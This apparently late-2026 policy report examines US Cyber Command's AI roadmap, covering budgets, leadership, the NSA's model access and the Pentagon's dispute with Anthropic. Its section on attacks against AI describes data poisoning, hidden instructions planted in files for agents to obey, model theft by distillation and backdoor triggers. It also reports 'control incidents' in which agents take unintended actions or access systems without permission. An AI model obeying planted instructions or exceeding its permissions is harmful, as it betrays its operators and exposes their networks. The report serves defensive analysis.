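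The NSA was still talking to AI companies in August. Defense One (2026) reported that an NSA official would not name the companies, say which models the agency used or disclose whether it had access to an unreleased one. "Access" could mean that the NSA uses a service the company controls, runs a copy inside a government system, or receives a model to test the security of classified networks. The effect on Cyber Command would depend on the type of access. A model that a few NSA specialists use for security testing would not help an operator on a Cyber Protection Team, but a copy on a shared top-secret network could serve both organizations.

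### Training people to use the tools

The fiscal 2027 request would add AI to the training that cyber personnel receive before they join their teams. The Pentagon as a whole is moving in the same direction. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that in November 2026 a senior official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training cybersecurity staff. This could matter more to scaling than any single tool, because if every new analyst knows how to question a model's answer, a unit no longer depends on the one enthusiast who ran the pilot.

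CYBERCOM 2.0, a separate plan to overhaul the military's cyber workforce, should also help. AI is only one of the specialties it covers, along with cloud security and industrial control systems. Rudd said the command was setting up three new bodies under the plan. A Cyber Talent Management Organization was to come first. A Cyber Innovation Warfare Center and an Advanced Cyber Training and Education Center would come later. Rudd expected them to start work "in the near term" but gave no dates.

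Representative Pat Fallon asked why the administration's budget request did not do more to support CYBERCOM 2.0, MeriTalk reported. Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, answered that the investment strategy emphasized the workforce's mastery of its skills, but did not explain whether the money is sufficient.

The command was also short of people. In 2025, during a hiring freeze, Hartman said that little more than half of its civilian posts were filled. Civilians tend to stay longer than service members, who change posts every few years, so these vacancies are a particular problem for work such as maintaining models and data standards. A year later, Rudd said Army specialists were helping the command fill civilian posts, and that it was using special authorities to hire faster and offer better terms. Rudd looked forward to "hiring more experts in 2026" but did not update Hartman's figure.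 Rudd also said the existing force was too small for the threat.

### Who is in charge of AI?

The command created the post of chief AI officer in 2025. Novotny, a one-star general, took the job that November and held it for about ten months. Novotny's successor, Green, had led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps for the military and intelligence agencies. Green had also been chief information officer of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and has a doctorate in systems engineering. This is a good background for making many separate systems work together, as the job requires.

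Green may find it harder to control other people's projects. "He needs to be the one-stop shop for AI," one of Matishak's sources said. In its statement on the appointment, the command welcomed Green and thanked Novotny but did not mention any power to merge or stop projects or to impose common standards.

Such power will matter more if the command carries out its fiscal 2027 plan to copy its AI task force across the whole organization. The plan is sensible in one respect, because a local task force knows its unit's problems and can adapt a tool to them. But more task forces could also build more tools of their own, each choosing its own data formats and vendors. The command needs someone at headquarters who can insist on shared standards while leaving the local groups free to experiment.

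Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington without waiting for funding, and by August 2026 the Army had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the Pentagon network every day, DefenseScoop reported. It is unclear whether headquarters sees Lexington as one of the copies it wants or as a local project that Green should bring into line.

### How much money is there?

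Cyber Command's dedicated AI project looks very small in fiscal 2026. Its funding is projected to grow greatly after that, but the Pentagon can change those projections in each year's budget.

| Fiscal year | Dedicated AI project | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5 million | Requested |
| 2027 | $138 million | Requested |
| 2028 | $124 million | Projected |
| 2029 | $50 million | Projected |
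| 2030 | $47 million | Projected |

The fiscal 2027 request is 2,660 percent larger than the 2026 request of $5 million. That increase, which Breaking Defense put in its headline, is correct but misleading, because the $5 million was never all the command had for AI. Other projects also pay for AI work, and the command created this one by moving money out of its operations budget, so some of the spending that looks new had previously been counted there.

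Congress had already given the command much more in the budget law of July 4, 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law provided $250 million "for the expansion of Cyber Command artificial intelligence lines of effort", according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. This is 50 times the fiscal 2026 request, and the command can use it until the end of September 2029. The phrase "lines of effort" suggests that lawmakers had the roadmap in mind, although the provision does not mention it.

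Early in 2026, Federal News Network reported in *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill in one* (2026) that the Pentagon planned to spend all its money from the reconciliation law in fiscal 2026. If it did, the command would have about $255 million for AI that year, and the $138 million requested for 2027 would be a cut of nearly half. But the Pentagon seems to have used the money more slowly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon had committed only 50 percent of its funds from the law almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee gave no separate figure for Cyber Command.

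The Pentagon classified its plans for the command's $250 million. The same law provided another $250 million for AI across the department, and the Pentagon published an outline for that money, including a department-wide generative AI platform and trials of AI agents. Some secrecy about cyber operations is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much of the command's money goes to shared data and computing rather than individual tools.

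The fiscal 2027 request covers four areas. Three are missions: offense, defense, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where AI would help analysts process large datasets and track adversaries. The fourth, "integrated foundational activities", matters most for scaling because it includes better command and control and the computing services that the other three need. Breaking Defense did not report how the $138 million is divided among the four.

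The projected fall to $50 million in fiscal 2029 is puzzling because a tool that spreads to more teams needs more licenses, computing time and support every year. Some decline would be natural, since building data stores and computing systems costs a lot at the start. The projections make sense if the command expects the services or its own operations budget to take over the recurring costs. If nobody has planned for that, the command could end up with tools it can't afford to run.

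### What has Congress approved for fiscal 2027?

The $138 million was still a request in mid-November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, because Congress had not passed a full-year defense spending law. The Senate's version, the Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was a draft dated November 15 and still awaiting committee action.

An authorization bill sets policy and recommends funding levels, while an appropriations bill provides the money. The House Armed Services Committee approved its authorization bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By August, three of the four House and Senate committees responsible for defense had acted on the president's budget request, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). It is unclear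 whether any of them changed the command's AI project. The Senate appropriators recommended about $1.07 trillion, almost exactly the total the president had requested, but the AI project is only roughly 0.01% of that, so removing it would not visibly change the total.

A late budget alone can hurt a project like this. When a fiscal year starts without a full-year spending law, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which generally keeps programs near the previous year's funding level and prevents the Pentagon from starting new ones. That is a nuisance for most programs, but it could postpone nearly all the work of one that expects to grow from $5 million to $138 million, unless the command has some of its $250 million left.

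## How does the roadmap address attacks on AI and attacks that use AI?

Officials say one aim of the roadmap is to counter "AI threats", a phrase that covers two jobs. One is protecting the military's own AI from people who want to steal, corrupt or trick it. The other is defending networks against people who use AI to attack them. The two can call for different defenses. A hacker could, without using AI, slip false records into the training data of a Pentagon intrusion detector, and better control of that data would help prevent this. Another hacker could use an AI agent to look for unpatched routers on a base that has no AI, and faster patching would help there.

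In Section 1554, the U.S. Congress required the roadmap to address both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. It also required a threat assessment, made with the Defense Intelligence Agency, that covered the danger to the Pentagon's AI systems and networks and included "actions planned to address that threat". Those actions would be the best guide to this part of the roadmap, but neither they nor the assessment appears to be public.

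Burgan reported that Haugh made a similar distinction in June 2024, when he said that Cyber Command and the NSA saw AI through two lenses, "cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity". "AI for cybersecurity" is broader than countering attacks that use AI, because defenders can also use AI against hackers who don't.

### How someone can attack an AI system

The NSA AI Security Center provides the best public guide to protecting military AI. Haugh's predecessor, General Paul Nakasone, announced the center in 2023 to bring together the agency's AI security work. The Pentagon reporter Joseph Clark wrote in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* that the center develops best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for national security agencies and defense contractors. An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national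 security challenge, according to a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *NSA AI Security Center*.

The center has since changed its name. Its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, now uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI" and defines the job as protecting such systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The center's future place in the agency is unclear. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026) that the NSA planned to start a reorganization in October 2026 that includes a new AI center.

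A model learns the wrong thing when someone corrupts its training data. If records of an intrusion are labeled "harmless", a detector may learn to ignore the intruder's method. The center's May 2025 guidance recommends digital signatures to authenticate trusted changes to a dataset, records of where the data came from, and trusted computing infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). These measures work well against tampering after collection, but they are less effective for a command that gathers much of its data on networks where an intruder may already be active, because the intruder can plant misleading traffic before anyone signs the file. The guidance also covers data drift, the gradual change in incoming data that makes an old detector less accurate.

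Even a model that learned the right things can be vulnerable to manipulated inputs. An attacker might alter a malicious program just enough to get it past a detector, or hide instructions in a file in the hope that a language model will obey them. Cyber defenders are unusually exposed to hidden instructions because their tools read attackers' files all day, and an agent can act on what it reads. In April 2026, the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing guidance on adopting agents carefully. NSA's later *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) includes the principles of human oversight of AI tools and least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs). If an agent can read a suspicious file but can't delete anything or send data out, a hacker gains much less by fooling it.

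A thief can steal a model by copying its files or by distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training a second model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of American models, as Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A hacker with a copy of one of Cyber Command's detectors could test malware against it in private until some of it went undetected.

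Suppliers can introduce any of these problems. In March 2026, the NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined Australia in expanding its guidance on AI supply chains, according to the change log for the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance covers six things a buyer should examine, which are training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Buyers should use it to draw up questions and requirements for vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. A buyer who examines only the model could miss malicious code in the software that loads it. This is a concern for freely available components, which attackers were targeting by August 2026, as Tucker reported in *Attackers are targeting open-source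 AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026). Cyber Command's 90-day pilots often try commercial tools and leave little time to trace where all six came from.

The center's October 2026 guidance, which the NSA (2026) issued with CISA and others, sets out ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user did not intend. Even without an attacker, an agent might access systems it has no permission to use, move sensitive data or break into another computer. The four purposes that Congress listed in 2022 do not mention this danger, although Section 1554's general reference to threats "to, and from" AI systems is broad enough to include it.

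### Which of these risks has the command tied to the roadmap?

Cyber Command does not appear to have publicly linked any of these risks to the roadmap by name. Rudd came closest in April 2026, when he told senators that the command wanted its data and analytic systems to be resilient enough "to function even under attack". He added that it had to deny advantages to adversaries who try to exploit its systems and data. He said some of this work takes place under the roadmap but did not specify which part. Haugh used almost the same words about resilience two years earlier.

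Cyber Command has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses in its detectors, but it could say which NSA guidance its pilots must follow without helping an attacker much. The NSA already describes the general risks in public, and the same general runs both organizations. The NSA "strongly" encourages organizations to adopt the October practices but does not require it, so it is unclear whether a pilot that ignored them would fail.

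The fiscal 2027 budget request is similarly brief. The passages that Breaking Defense quoted mention "AI assurance" only as one item in a list, with no separate sum, no test that a tool must pass and no indication of who would do the testing. It is unclear what the command would measure to show improvement. One useful figure would be how often friendly hackers fool a tool before and after each change of model. The Army's requirements for Project Griffin, which include a kill switch and a record of every action, are much more specific.

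The Pentagon may issue more detailed, department-wide rules. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the defense secretary to write a security policy for all the department's AI within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026, and to report on threats and protective measures by August 31. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met either deadline. The policy would apply to Cyber Command's tools whether or not the roadmap mentions them.

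### What officials know about adversaries' AI

In his April 2024 statement, Haugh projected that China and Russia would use AI to "develop autonomous cyber weapon systems to optimize offensive cyber operations". He did not say when, or how much these systems would do without a human.

Two years later, officials said that adversaries were already using AI, but they did not confirm the projection. Rudd told senators that adversaries "employ AI for similar purposes as we do", and that automation and autonomy, sometimes enabled by AI, were producing disruptive weapons and tools around the world. He did not tell them that China or Russia had built an autonomous cyber weapon. A week earlier, Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton*, had told the House Armed Services Committee that hackers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in cyber operations. Sutton's most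 concrete example was North Korea, which had used AI to help create fake identities that got its IT workers hired by Western companies. Sutton also said that criminals were using AI to write malware, choose victims and produce more convincing phishing messages.

Sutton relied on industry research for the claim about the four countries, and cited Google's February 2026 report that hackers were using its Gemini models at every stage of an operation. Google can see what people ask its models, so the report is good evidence that hackers use AI. It is weaker evidence that the AI acts autonomously, because a hacker who consults Gemini at every stage may still make every decision. Google also can't see what a Chinese military unit runs on its own servers. Officials may have secret intelligence about that, but the public evidence comes largely from what American companies observe of their own customers.

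The NSA went a little further in September 2026. Its hygiene guide states that adversaries "increasingly use AI to automate the intrusion lifecycle" and that attackers are targeting badly configured and unpatched networks more often, but it gives no count of such attacks. Most of its advice would have been familiar ten years ago: keeping an inventory of what is on the network, requiring more than a password to log in, installing updates, and dividing the network into segments and monitoring it continuously. The NSA says it checked these measures against AI-generated attack plans and flaws found by AI. That is encouraging, but a written plan is an easier test than an agent that can adapt when its first attempt fails.

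A test on the government's own systems suggests how much AI could change cyberattacks. Senator Mark Warner said at a June 2026 hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed the claim to Rudd. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version, which Finley reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). According to the official, Mythos had found certain flaws within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The milder version is more likely to be accurate, since the official drew a technical distinction that the senator's brief remark left out. Even that version is alarming, because a defender who learns of a flaw still has to repair it, which may take weeks on a military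 network.

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said it was "inevitable" that criminals and adversaries would use advanced AI widely. They judged that recent AI discoveries affecting some current encryption did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to it, but they urged companies and agencies to upgrade quickly.

### Should the command run Chinese models?

Novotny's willingness to let operators use Chinese-made open models is in tension with the government's own guidance, which tells buyers to examine where a model and its training data came from. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give the US military a full account. Novotny seemed comfortable with some danger. According to Axios, he told a panel in April 2026 that the point of the military is at some scale "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

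The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) makes the political case against such models. It is an opinion piece by a Vanderbilt University team that studied the internal documents of a Beijing firm with ties to the Chinese state, and it argues that China is about to run the largest influence operation in history by letting the world download its AI. A model's slant on Taiwan would hardly affect its ability to take malware apart, but it could mislead an analyst who used the model to summarize intelligence on China.

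The command could run an open model on an isolated server so that it couldn't send data to its maker, but isolation would not remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers can look for backdoors, but they can't try every possible input, so a clean result doesn't prove that the model is safe.

Cyber Command still has sensible reasons to keep Chinese models available. Chinese hackers may well use them, and defenders who study the same models can learn their strengths and weaknesses. Defenders can do this in a sandbox, which is far less risky than putting a model in charge of a detector on the Pentagon network. Novotny described being able to run such models if operators wanted one, but did not describe a decision to deploy them. The command has not published a rule about where they may run.

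### The dispute over Anthropic's models

With an American commercial model, the command knows much more about the supplier, but the supplier usually keeps more control because it can set terms of use, change the model or withdraw it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about this kind of control, and Axios presented the command's model-switching plan as a way to largely sidestep it.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March 2026, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed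 from the department's systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have fallen in early September.

Meanwhile, the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers inside the agency, according to a report described in Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Both reports concern the NSA, so they do not show which models Cyber Command's operators had. But they show that a government decision can cut off access to a model as quickly as a vendor's can, which is a strong argument for being able to switch models.

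On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

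A military that depends on an AI model has reason to worry that the supplier could restrict its use. But if companies risk exclusion whenever they insist on limits, the Pentagon may end up choosing among the suppliers most willing to agree with it, who don't necessarily have the safest models.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The September ruling still stood then, so Cyber Command's "no politics" approach to choosing models had at least one political limit.
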